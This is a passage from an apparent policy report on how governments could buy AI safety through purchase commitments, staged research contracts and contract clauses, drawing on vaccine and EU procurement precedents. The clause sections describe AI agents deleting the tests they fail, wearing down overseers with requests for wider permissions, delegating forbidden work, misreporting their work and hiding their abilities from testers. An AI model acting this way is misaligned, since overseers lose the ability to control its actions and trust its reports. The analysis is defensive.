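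The most recent evaluation used the pentavalent, rotavirus and HPV vaccines as comparisons, and drew on interviews with 71 experts and more than 80 documents. According to Gavi, the evaluators concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage above what other vaccines achieved, and that it had increased supply by making manufacturers more confident of demand. They added that demand might have been high even without the commitment, because the disease was so common.

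They found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines. But it had been very successful at changing how manufacturers packaged existing ones. GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, and multi-dose vials helped raise supply and reduce the cost of each dose.

Even the growth in supply may be due less to the commitment than the timing suggests. GSK built a $411 million factory in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year. It began planning the factory in 2004, three years before the pledge, and told Dalberg that it had decided to expand there before the commitment took effect. GSK may still have chosen to use more of the factory for pneumococcal vaccine because of the subsidy, but the company has not said when it made that choice. Pfizer decided to invest after the announcement, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the commitment.

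### The dispute over price and competition

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, thinks the donors picked the wrong problem. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had existed since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. By 2020 Pfizer and GSK had received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. Years earlier, an executive at the Serum Institute of India had predicted that "maybe a few crumbs" would be left for companies like his. The institute, the first manufacturer from a developing country to qualify, received $75 million.

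MSF also objects that Pfizer and GSK lowered their prices by only about 15% in a decade. It argues that the designers knew too little about the firms' costs to bargain well, and recommends that future buyers insist on seeing cost data.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the right benchmark is the lowest price at which a firm would take part, which may be much higher than its production cost. The subsidy might not cover the whole cost of a factory, and a low price for Gavi could lead richer countries to demand discounts too. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose in 2019, and the US government paid $137. A small discount to those buyers could have cost the firms more than they earned from Gavi.

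Even so, the designers concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have accepted less, because both stayed in the programme when the price fell to $2.90. Dalberg's modelling supports this. Dalberg estimates that manufacturers needed an annual return of 10% to 20%, which a low-cost firm selling 750 million doses at $3.50 could have earned without a subsidy. A high-cost firm had only a 60% chance of accepting the terms even with the subsidy. The donors wanted both firms for security of supply and set a single price ceiling, so the low-cost firm benefited from terms meant to attract the high-cost one. A purchase commitment open to any AI developer would have the same problem if one developer already met most of the requirements and another had to start from scratch.

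MSF and the evaluators largely agree about competition. The evaluators judged the commitment relatively ineffective at lowering prices, which they thought was probably due to Serum's late arrival and how the subsidy worked. Kremer and colleagues suggest that keeping some of the fund for later tenders may have encouraged Serum to enter. But Serum also received substantial research funding, and it told Dalberg that the commitment was irrelevant to its plans. The cheaper vaccine has spread slowly. In 2024, 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses of a pneumococcal vaccine, but only nine low- and middle-income countries were using the lowest-cost one, according to SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026).

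There is less agreement about the shortages. MSF counts a shortfall of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access. It blames forecasts that were too low and manufacturers who built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. The later evaluators confirm the early shortages but say the forecasts were persistently too high, which made manufacturers less confident. Both could be right about different years. Either way, the contracts left manufacturers with most of the risk of a bad forecast, although Gavi and its partners were much better placed to influence demand.

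### Covid-19 vaccines bought before approval

In 2020 governments made purchase commitments for vaccines that were much further from completion. That July, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that had not yet entered its final trial. The government would pay on delivery, and only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine. The FDA had already said it expected a Covid-19 vaccine to prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least half of the people who received it. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was 95% effective against the disease in its trial, and the FDA authorised it in December.

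A regulator with legal powers, its own scientists and access to the trial data decided whether a vaccine worked, and would have done so even if the government had bought nothing. The buyer therefore did not need to write its own definition of a working vaccine or hire anyone to test for it.

The same test protected buyers when a vaccine performed poorly. In November 2020, the European Commission signed a contract for up to 405 million doses with CureVac, another German company. CureVac's vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial, and the company withdrew its application for approval in October 2021. The EU did not have to take the doses, but it had made a large payment up front.

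These agreements show that companies will finish a product quickly when governments promise to buy it, but they don't show how much the promise sped up the work. Pfizer took no research funding from the US government, although its partner BioNTech had a German government grant. Several competitors received public money for trials and factories in addition to purchase orders. All of these companies also expected enormous demand from the rest of the world.

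### Safety properties that resemble a late-stage vaccine

Vaccine commitments helped manufacturers finish, scale up and adapt products that were already well advanced. Trials could measure whether the products worked, and an established body could certify the result. The pneumococcal programme provides little evidence that purchase commitments lead to inventions, but it was a weak test because the donors had deliberately chosen a disease with vaccines in late trials.

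As with these vaccines, methods for protecting model weights already exist, and an auditor could check that a developer had installed them. But thefts of frontier models are too rare and too secret for a trial like the Gambian one to show what share of thefts a given set of measures prevents. The government would have to rely on the judgement of security experts when buying the measures.

Resistance to misuse is easier to measure, because testers can record how often and how quickly they get dangerous instructions out of a model, but attackers change their methods. Pneumococcus presents a similar problem, because other strains can spread where a vaccine has suppressed its targets. In a Finnish trial that Gavi cites, vaccinated children had 57% fewer ear infections from the strains in Wyeth's vaccine but 33% more from other strains, and their ear infections overall fell by only 6%. A model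 trained to resist the attacks in a government's test could likewise get an excellent score while determined attackers switched to other methods. The switch need not cancel the benefit, since invasive pneumococcal disease among young American children fell by 75% after the same vaccine came into use. But the government would need testers who kept inventing attacks that the developer had not seen.

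Making safety tests harder over time would conflict with the protection that vaccine manufacturers enjoyed. The criteria for their vaccines could only become looser, and assessors judged serotype coverage by 2008 data for the life of the programme. This was reasonable for a disease whose common strains shift over years. But a leading AI developer now releases a frontier model about every seven weeks, so a government that froze its tests for a decade would soon be paying for obsolete safeguards. If it kept the right to make the tests harder, a developer could spend money meeting one standard and then fail a stricter one.

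A reliable detector of deception in AI models presents the same problem as the protein vaccines. Until researchers agree on a test that shows whether such a detector works, a government cannot specify what it is promising to buy.

Frontier AI also lacks a comparable certifier. WHO was already prequalifying vaccines when the donors made their pledge, and the FDA had been judging new medicines for decades before Covid-19. CAISI has tested frontier models, but to do the same job it would need a published pass mark and the authority to fail a supplier that the government wanted to use.

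Inspection access most resembles what the pneumococcal commitment did best, which was getting manufacturers to adapt a vaccine they already had. Gavi's countries needed multi-dose vials more than rich customers did. AI developers could similarly adapt their models for one unusual buyer by setting up a reading room for inspectors or giving government testers a copy of the model without safeguards. This requires little new science, and inspectors would know at once whether they had received the access.

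## Buying research in stages: European pre-commercial procurement and its relatives

A government that can't yet specify a reliable detector of deception can still pay several firms to try to build one. The usual European model is pre-commercial procurement (PCP), which the European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007) set out for the member states. The Commission was worried about a gap with the United States, whose public bodies were buying about $50 billion of research and development a year, 20 times as much as Europe's. Defence and space accounted for most of the difference. The Internet Protocol and GPS came out of American research purchases of this kind.

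### From five designs to two working products

A PCP starts from a public need that no product on the market meets. The buyer issues one tender for the whole programme and usually divides the work into three phases. In the first, each firm checks whether its idea is feasible and delivers a design with an estimate of costs and benefits. In the second, the firms build prototypes, and the buyer assesses how well they meet its requirements. In the third, the firms make a small batch of the product and test it in the public service that would use it. The buyer keeps only the best firms after each of the first two phases. In the Commission's illustration, five companies submit designs, three build prototypes and two reach the field test.

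At least two firms should reach the last phase, so that the buyer doesn't depend on one supplier. A companion paper, the European Commission's *Example of a possible approach for procuring R&D services* (2007), suggests basing the number of entrants on the field's usual success rate. For example, if half the firms are likely to fail at each of the two evaluations, the buyer needs to start with eight to have two left. A buyer can skip the design phase if the technology is already past that stage.

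The firms bid fixed prices, so the buyer pays the planned cost of the research and each firm covers its own overruns. This is push funding, since a firm that does the work gets paid even if its prototype loses.

The two sides also share the rights to the results. If the state owned all the rights, firms would charge more and would have no reason to develop the product for other customers. In a PCP, the firm normally keeps its intellectual property and charges the state less in return. The state can use the results for its own purposes for free. It can also require the firm to license the technology to others on fair terms, and take the rights back if the firm fails to exploit them within an agreed period.

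That last right could be valuable for AI safety. A company that invents a good way of monitoring AI agents might prefer to sell it exclusively to one frontier developer. A government that had paid for the research under these terms could make the company license it to the other developers, though they would not have to use it.

### No promise to buy

When the research ends, the state has bought no product beyond some test units. If it wants the product at scale, it holds a new competition open to the firms that dropped out and to companies that took no part in the research. The Commission's diagram shows all five original firms at this stage, plus a newcomer, Company X.

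The Commission separates the stages partly because the state learns only at the end whether the new products are better than others then on sale. There are also legal reasons: a guaranteed order for a favoured firm could amount to state aid, which EU law restricts, and world trade rules let a European buyer limit a research tender to European firms, but not a later purchase of products.

The separation makes the future sale a weaker incentive. Suppose supplying the finished product would earn a profit of £40 million, and five firms start with equal chances. If the state promised at the outset to buy from the best of them, each firm's expected profit would be £8 million. Now suppose the state makes no promise, there is an even chance it will buy at all, and an outsider is as likely to win as any one of the five. Each firm's expected profit falls to about £3.3 million.

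A firm may enter anyway, because the state pays for the research and the firm can sell the result elsewhere. But that right is worth little if nobody else wants the product, so the Commission accepted that exclusive development can make sense when the state is the only interested customer. Only the state wants a reading room for inspectors, so a government would do better to order one under an ordinary contract than to offer the developer the right to sell it to others.

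British research competitions also often fund research separately from any purchase of the resulting product. The UK government's *Funding competition SBRI*, which offered £2 million to £7 million a project for quantum navigation and timing systems in 2023, did "not cover the purchase of any solution".

Since 2014, European law has included a procedure called the innovation partnership, which combines research and purchase. The buyer and one or more firms agree on performance levels and a maximum cost before the research begins. If the product meets those terms, the buyer can purchase it without another competition. Scotland's version, in the *Rules Implementing the Public Contracts Directive*, adds that the value of the purchase must not be out of proportion to the investment needed to develop the product. An innovation partnership with a single firm comes close to an advance purchase agreement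 that also funds the research.

Public buyers have made little use of it. Edquist and Quinot (2025) partly blame the directive, which they think is too vague to work from. Another likely obstacle is that the buyer has to specify the performance it wants before anyone has done the research, when it knows least about what is possible. A buyer seeking a detector of deception would face the same problem that made a purchase commitment premature.

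The Commission now wants to replace the procedure. It proposed a Public Procurement Act on 9 September 2026, according to Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. Under the new innovation procedure, the buyer would describe a problem instead of a product, test the proposed solutions, and then buy directly from the successful firm or firms (Loyens & Loeff, *From three Directives to one Regulation*). Clifford Chance's *EU public procurement reform* (2026) describes plans from before the formal proposal, which allowed up to two years of testing, with milestone payments up front, and then up to five years of purchases without a new competition.

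Those periods would suit a secure data centre or a method of testing models better than a model. If a leading developer keeps releasing a frontier model about every seven weeks, it will release about 15 during two years of testing. The buyer would have to validate something that carries over from one model to the next, such as the developer's security measures, or else spend five years buying a model that was already out of date when the purchases began.

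The proposed Act does not include PCP. Loyens & Loeff report that the Commission has reserved it for a parallel proposal, the European Innovation Act. Wolf's *EU Innovation Act* says that proposal arrived after a significant delay. Mondaq's *The Commission's roadmap for procuring innovation* says an earlier report on innovation in EU procurement had recommended an EU-wide, fast-track version of PCP.

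A better procedure may not be enough if public bodies have little reason to use it. The *Innovation procurement uptake report* (2025) finds that EU rules, unlike those of other leading countries, do not oblige public buyers to purchase in ways that favour innovation. StepUp StartUps' *Public Sector Services and AI* (2025) finds a similar gap in AI, where the main hurdle is the lack of structured processes for matching AI to what public services need and securing its long-term use. A firm deciding whether to develop a safety tool for European governments would have good reason to doubt that a successful trial would lead to a sale.

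### Supercomputers and a science cloud

The closest European precedents for frontier AI come from scientific computing. PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing centres, put about €9 million into a competition for more energy-efficient supercomputers. Three firms installed pilot machines, one each in Italy, France and Germany. The Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme, sought computers suited to simulating the brain, and Cray and a team from IBM and Nvidia each delivered a pilot system to the Jülich research centre in Germany. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, led a group of research organisations that spent about €5.3 million on a shared cloud service for science. Four consortia produced designs, three built prototypes and two ran pilots.

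These competitions produced working systems, and companies as large as IBM took part for sums tiny relative to their revenue. That is mildly encouraging for a government that wants frontier developers to compete for a research contract. But the suppliers were mostly adapting technology they already sold or were about to sell, and the buyers wanted faster, cheaper or more efficient computing, which many other customers also want.

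Counting how many pilots led to a purchase would be a poor test of the method. Buyers in recent projects have not had time to purchase anything, which lowers the figure. Public bodies that volunteer for a subsidised pilot are probably keener than most to buy the result, which raises it. Some would have bought a similar product without the pilot. And a field test that shows a product doesn't work saves the buyer money, even though no purchase follows.

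### How much the buyer should specify

In the vaccine commitments, the buyer specified exactly what would qualify. Research buyers have more choice about how much to specify. Edquist and Quinot favour functional procurement, in which the buyer describes the job it wants done and leaves the design to the suppliers. EU law already encourages this. A buyer can go further and let firms decide which problem to work on.

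The US Air Force has tried both ends of this range. For years it had offered small firms research contracts on narrow topics that specified the technology it wanted. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021). They used evaluators' scores to compare firms that narrowly won a contract with firms that narrowly lost. These firms were probably alike in most other ways, so later differences between them were likely to be effects of the contract.

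Winning an open contract made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to win later military contracts outside the small-business programme. Winning a narrow one had neither effect, and mainly made the firm more likely to win further contracts from the same programme. The open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of military work, but the researchers found signs that this did not fully explain the result and that openness itself mattered.

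The comparison of near-winners with near-losers is much stronger evidence than anything available on the European pilots, but it measures the effect of a contract on firms close to the cut-off, which may differ from the effect on the best applicants. The firms were small and the first contracts modest, so the findings may not carry over to a developer with billions in revenue. The open competitions were also only a few years old at the time of the study, which is a short time for judging military technology.

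For AI safety, the measures of success matter more than any of this. Venture capital goes to firms that investors expect to find paying customers. A firm free to choose its own topic will therefore tend to choose safety work that customers already want, even if the main reason for public funding is that most of the benefit of safety goes to people who never pay for it. Companies would probably propose many tools to stop a chatbot leaking customer data, and few to detect a model that hides its abilities from its testers. A government could instead name the danger and let firms choose the method, roughly as the Commission now proposes for its innovation procedure.

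A purchase commitment can't be so open, because a firm needs to know in advance what it must do to be paid. The Air Force findings are therefore a reason to keep research contracts loose, but they are little help in writing the conditions for a guaranteed sale.

### Britain's research scheme for AI

Britain's Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which now has a budget of up to £180 million, opened with four challenges on 31 August 2026. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes the scheme's focus as pre-commercial research and development. Contracts run from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1 million to £3 million. At £2 million each, the full £180 million would pay for about 90 contracts.

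Only start-ups and small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK can apply, which rules out the leading frontier developers. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* that at least half of a contract's value must go on research and development. The technology should be past basic research but may still need testing. As in the European model, firms keep the rights to what they create, and the government gets a licence to use the results for public purposes. Winning a contract does not guarantee that any department will use the product. In that respect the scheme offers less than Britain's chip commitment, under which the state promised to buy finished hardware.

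When the government consulted suppliers in the spring, it was considering contracts of 12 to 24 months, worth up to £5 million each, according to Stotles' *Request for Information*. It wanted proof-of-concept demonstrators, not finished commercial products, and did not intend to make money from the intellectual property.

One of the four challenges concerns safety and security. The government and the National Cyber Security Centre are looking for a way to help an organisation's head of information security judge the risks of a particular AI agent in a particular setting. Firms can also, or instead, propose ways to reduce those risks through monitoring, controls and the design of the surrounding system. Sovereign AI prefers solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source frameworks.

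This is useful work, and some of it resembles AI control, but the challenge sets no condition on the model inside the agent. An organisation could install the winning tool around a frontier model whose developer had changed nothing, and the tool would protect the organisations that installed it.

The first two contracts went to challenges other than the security one. Arondite won £3.1 million to help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems. Doubleword won £2 million for an 18-month project that will give government access to open-weight models (which anyone can download) running on computers in Britain. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced both contracts on 2 December, two months after the first application deadline. Wraight reports that a second round opens on 7 December, so the security challenge may still produce a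 winner.

Arondite's project could indirectly help a government impose safety conditions. It should let the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the systems underneath. If that works, the ministry can more easily drop a developer that refuses its terms, provided another developer accepts them.

### What a research budget could pay for

A scheme of this size could easily fund a staged competition for a safety tool. Suppose a government paid five teams £250,000 each to design a deception detector, three teams £1 million each to build prototypes, and two teams £3 million each to test theirs in use. The total would be £10.25 million, less than 6% of the British budget. The government would not have to define a perfect detector at the start, because it could revise its criteria after each phase. Test methods and secure hardware could be developed in the same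 way, although hardware prototypes would cost more.

The last phase would be the hardest to arrange. A small firm can develop its detector on open-weight models, but the government would want to know whether it works on leading developers' closed models. Many methods of detecting deception need access to a model's internals, which ordinary customers don't get. The government would have to persuade at least one frontier developer to take part, and might need to pay for that separately.

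Training a frontier model is another matter. California's legal threshold of 10^26 operations gives a rough idea of the cost. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the training run would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, this would cost about $139 million. Newer chips can do the work for less, but the figure leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments that precede the final one.

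The £180 million British budget (about $234 million) could pay for one such run but not the two that PCP needs, since at least two firms should reach the last phase. The scheme's largest allowed contract, £10 million, would cover about 9% of a single run. The United States could afford two runs, since it was already spending far more on buying research two decades ago. But the leading developers train their models anyway, with money from customers and investors, so a government that paid for the whole model would mostly be replacing private money.

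A government could more sensibly pay a developer only for the additional safety work. For example, several developers might compete for contracts to design better protection for model weights that pay for the engineering but not the training run. The hypothetical developer faced $200 million in compliance costs and a loss of $1.64 billion from a 30-day delay. A large research budget could cover the compliance costs but hardly the loss from the delay, so the state would have to choose work that the developer can do without holding back a release.

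It would also have to avoid paying for work the developer would have done anyway. In Europe this is partly a legal matter, because a research contract priced above the market rate normally counts as state aid. Competition among developers should keep the price down, but it can't show whether the winner would have improved its security without the contract.

Britain has a faster route if it wants to work with one particular developer. Sanchez-Graells points out in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies award a contract for a prototype directly, without a competition and without necessarily taking ownership of the result. He thinks this could cause problems when combined with the government's plans for light-touch buying of AI prototypes. A direct award would let the state pay a frontier developer to build an inspection interface for its model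 within months, but without rival bids, the state would have little idea whether the price was fair.

Staged research could also help a government design a purchase commitment. The Commission expected buyers to learn from the phases which requirements were realistic, and a government could base a pass mark on a field test of two detectors. It could then offer an advance market commitment to any supplier whose detector met that mark. Somebody other than the finalists should write the specification, since the finalists would lobby for their own designs. The government might do better to pay frontier developers for using a qualifying detector than to pay the inventor for supplying one, because a detector that sits in a government laboratory makes no model safer.

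## Which safety properties can be written into a contract

A purchase commitment works only if the properties it requires are contractible, meaning that the buyer, the supplier and a court can all tell whether the supplier delivered them. The court matters even if nobody sues. If a minister and a developer both know that a model is evasive but neither could prove it to a judge, the government can't safely withhold payment, and the developer knows that.

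### Why the unwritten part suffers

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, uses private prisons as its main example of a service that no contract can fully describe. A state can specify cell size, but it can hardly specify how guards should treat prisoners in every situation. A private operator on a fixed fee keeps any savings, so it has a reason to hire cheaper guards with less training. It has less reason to make improvements, because it must bargain with the state for extra payment and share the gain.

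Suppose an AI developer has a fixed-price contract that doesn't mention how closely its staff watch for attacks after release. Cutting the monitoring team would save the developer $10 million a year and increase the expected harm to other people by $30 million. The developer keeps the $10 million, so it cuts the team. The developer is also discouraged from building a safeguard that the contract doesn't mention, even one worth more than it costs, because the government could bargain down the payment once the safeguard is built. Economists call this hold-up.

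Hart and his coauthors conclude that the state should consider running a service itself when hidden cost-cutting could do serious damage. Most governments could not train a frontier model, but they could own the building that houses one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes highly secure data centres that the US government would own and run with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

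*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, describes a different problem. When a seller has several tasks and the buyer can measure only one, paying for that one draws effort away from the rest. For example, suppose a developer has ten safety engineers to divide between resisting misuse and investigating strange behaviour. On either job, the first five engineers each prevent $4 million of harm, and each additional engineer prevents $1 million. The developer splits the team evenly and prevents $40 million of harm. If a government then offers a bonus for every extra point on a misuse test, and the developer moves all ten engineers to misuse, the harm prevented falls to $25 million.

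Holmström and Milgrom show that a flat fee can be better than a strong bonus when important work is hard to measure. This is a problem for purchase commitments, which motivate developers by paying for results. A single pass mark draws less effort away from unmeasured work than a bonus per point, because a developer that has passed gains nothing from further effort on the test. The government could also pay separately for a minimum number of staff to do the work it can't measure.

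### Staying within permissions

Public buyers already have a routine for turning principles into contract terms. They translate a principle such as human control into a requirement, and then into a clause (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*). The clause may set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a criterion for comparing bids, or a test that the product must pass before the buyer accepts it. One example in the paper requires that a human can override every AI recommendation, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

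AI agents can work for hours without supervision, so a government might want them to respect the limits it sets. It could write:

> The authority will run the model on 500 tasks of up to 24 hours each, in an environment that records every action. The model must complete at least 80% of the tasks and must never attempt an action outside the written permissions.

The completion rate stops a model from passing by doing nothing. But a developer could train the model to ask for wider permissions at every step until a tired official approved everything. Abbasi and colleagues warn about this kind of oversight, which exists on paper but is unusable because of time pressure or a poor interface. The government could limit the model to three requests per task. It would also have to count the actions of any agent the model instructed as the model's own, or the model could delegate forbidden work.

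Harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions is a harder problem. An agent with the right to edit a software project might delete the tests that its own code fails. The log would record the deletion, but a court would find no breach unless the contract's drafters had thought to forbid it.

Even so, this clause has an unusual strength because the log records the conduct the government cares about, and the same rule can apply to every task after delivery.

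### Protecting the weights

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines the five security levels usually used to rate the protection of model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that worked on it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. That is enough to keep out criminal syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a state.

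A government that wanted better protection might write:

> From the first day of training, the supplier must keep every copy of the model's weights in facilities that meet Security Level 4.

The levels describe the attackers that a developer should be able to stop, but a court can't test whether a developer would stop a foreign intelligence service. The contract therefore needs to list the security measures required. A list copied from an ordinary data centre standard would be incomplete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that such standards don't yet define model weights as critical data. A supplier could comply in full and still protect the weights no better than any other large file.

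### What Security Level 5 requires

The most developed list is for the highest security level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published it in March as a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the draft, contributors may not endorse all of it. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

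Under the draft, the developer keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. Each enclave sits in one building with continuous walls, double-door entrances and shielding against stray radio signals. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

The simplest safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief who had defeated every other control would need 23 days to copy them out at one megabyte a second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. But the lower limit allows only about 1,700 words of text a second, which is very little for a company running thousands of agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

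The draft leaves the limit and many other numbers to the developer, along with the decision about which models need protection. It also makes the company's own security chief, or a site manager, responsible for accrediting the facility. These choices make sense in a voluntary standard, but in a contract they would let a supplier set a generous limit, exempt its best model and accredit its own facility. A government would have to set the numbers, name the models (including unfinished and modified versions) and appoint the assessor.

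A purchase contract couldn't effectively require every safety property. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on AI models, but concede that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt that private background checks are adequate without government help. If a contract required government-grade vetting and the government was slow to provide it, a court might well excuse the supplier.

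Several of the measures take years to prepare. Before a chip's design goes to the factory, engineers must include features that keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip and prevent the host computer from reading it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip makers generally don't try to defend against physical attack. Secure buildings and vetted staff also take time. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

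These lead times are a strong argument for committing in advance. A government that waited until 2029 to ask for SL5 could not change chips that had already left the factory. But a promise to buy AI services would probably not pay for secure data centres, because Nevo expects full-scale ones to cost tens of billions of dollars and the hypothetical government contract was worth $1 billion a year. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that a scheme based on federal purchasing can't be too strict, because developers can choose not to take part.

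The draft is mainly for models that developers use internally to automate AI research. It doesn't suit a model on public sale, because a model in a sealed network can't answer customers over the internet. A government could ask for SL5 during training and for powerful internal models, and accept a lower level once a model goes on sale.

### Resisting misuse

A clause on misuse could fix the effort that testers put into an attack:

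> Ten testers chosen by the authority may spend 500 hours in total trying to obtain usable instructions for any weapon on the attached list. The supplier passes if a panel of three specialists finds that they obtained none.

A supplier could pass the test by slowing the service until the testers ran out of time, or by blocking their accounts. It could also make the model refuse every question about biology. The government would have to require normal service for the testers and a minimum score on harmless scientific questions. It would also need to approve later updates, since the supplier could otherwise relax the safeguards after the test.

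A more stubborn problem is that a test can miss a small failure rate that still matters to an attacker. Suppose each attempt to trick the model has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The model would have about a 22% chance of resisting all 300 attempts in a test and passing. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The government can reduce this gap by buying more testing hours, but some attackers will always have more time than the testers.

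The panel also adds uncertainty, because its specialists may disagree about whether vague instructions are usable, and both sides would have to accept the majority's decision as final.

### Admitting failure

Users of AI agents need to know when the work has gone wrong. A government could plant failures and see whether the model reports them:

> The authority will set 400 tasks and secretly make half of them impossible, for example by removing a file. The model's final report must disclose the failure in at least 98% of the impossible tasks.

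The easiest way for a model to pass the test is to end every report with a warning that some work may be incomplete. The government could prevent this by requiring each warning to specify what is missing, and by allowing false warnings on at most 5% of the tasks the model completed.

But planted failures are easy to check because the government knows the right answer. An agent that skims 40 documents and claims to have read them carefully has also misreported its work, and the government might have to reread all 40 to find out. The problem that Holmström and Milgrom described is worst for claims like this. A developer could train its model to report missing files perfectly and do nothing to stop it from exaggerating how carefully it worked.

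The word "honest" would also lead to disputes in court, because a false report might be a lie or a mistake. The clause avoids these disputes by penalising any false report, whatever the reason.

Of the four properties, staying within permissions is the easiest to write into a contract, because logs can record each breach. Weight protection comes next, since an assessor can confirm that the measures are in place but not that they would stop a thief. Assessing resistance to misuse depends more on sampling and expert judgement, and a contract can cover honest reporting only for failures that somebody can plant or later discover. Ordinary customers will pay for permissions and honest reports anyway, because these mostly benefit whoever is using the model. A purchase commitment can add most by requiring weight protection and resistance to misuse, which benefit people who never buy the model. Of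 these two, weight protection is easier to put in a contract.

### Results, methods or evidence

A government can specify the result it wants, the methods the supplier must use, or the evidence the supplier must provide. Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in seven American regimes, including those for nuclear plants, health records and payment cards, and found that many combined several approaches.

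Rules that specify results rather than methods suit suppliers who work in different conditions. American chemical plants had to meet 18 performance standards but could choose how to meet them. A university that kept dangerous chemicals in one laboratory could control access to that building, whereas a fixed rule might have required a fence around the whole campus. This approach fails if the bad result is rare, hidden or too large to compensate for, as the theft of a frontier model could be.

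Rules about methods work best when suppliers have similar systems, as businesses that handle payment cards do. An inspector can easily check whether a supplier follows the rules, but the supplier may come to treat the checklist as the goal. Rules also go out of date. Auditors found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The payment card standard reduces this problem by letting a business use a different method if it can show that the method achieves the same objective.

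A safety case, the most ambitious form of evidence, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that its agent can't leak classified files because it has no outside connection, and support this with network diagrams and failed attempts to break out. A safety case can address a new design that existing checklists don't cover. It fails when the reader misses a weak step in the argument, or when the evidence concerns something other than the real system. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

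The argument's top-level claim must also be precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic for lacking a measurable security threshold. The company had promised to evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If a contract used that wording, the supplier and the government could dispute what "highly" and "most" require.

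A court can tell whether a safety case was delivered, but is poorly placed to decide whether it is correct. The contract should therefore make payment depend on whether a named panel accepts the safety case. A court can then check what the panel decided, but the government has to rely on the panel's skill and independence.

To protect model weights, a contract could sensibly require a short list of methods and a safety case for any substitute. The list would need to go further than the law. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, from January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to protect weights against theft and tampering, so a clause in similar words would add no protection.

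### Ada and the limits of a required method

The Pentagon has tried to make software more reliable by requiring a particular method for writing it. In the 1970s its systems used an estimated 450 programming languages and dialects, and often only the original contractor could maintain a system. The Pentagon commissioned a new language, Ada, and in 1983 required it for new mission-critical software. In 1987 it extended the rule to most other software it bought or developed. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) reviewed the results.

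The reviewers concluded that in weapons and similar systems, Ada gave the Pentagon better software that cost less over its lifetime. Because the Pentagon's data were poor, they relied partly on anecdotes and expert judgement. Two members of their committee also represented firms that sold Ada products. For other kinds of systems, the reviewers thought the rule often did harm. Good Ada compilers, the programs that turn code into a form computers can run, were expensive and arrived years late. Commercial products increasingly worked with other languages, and some managers gave up useful tools for building screens and menus because they didn't produce Ada code.

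Many managers ignored the Ada rule. Officials granted most requests for waivers, but the National Research Council counted only 31 waivers since 1992. In 1994 just a third of the mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada, and more than a fifth was in C, which the Pentagon had never approved. The number of languages did fall, though standardisation across the computer industry was probably part of the reason.

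The Pentagon had also hoped that commercial firms would adopt Ada, but fewer than 5% of American programmers used it. The Pentagon was a dominant buyer of software when it began the project. By the 1990s the commercial market had grown so much that the Pentagon was still a large buyer but no longer a dominant one.

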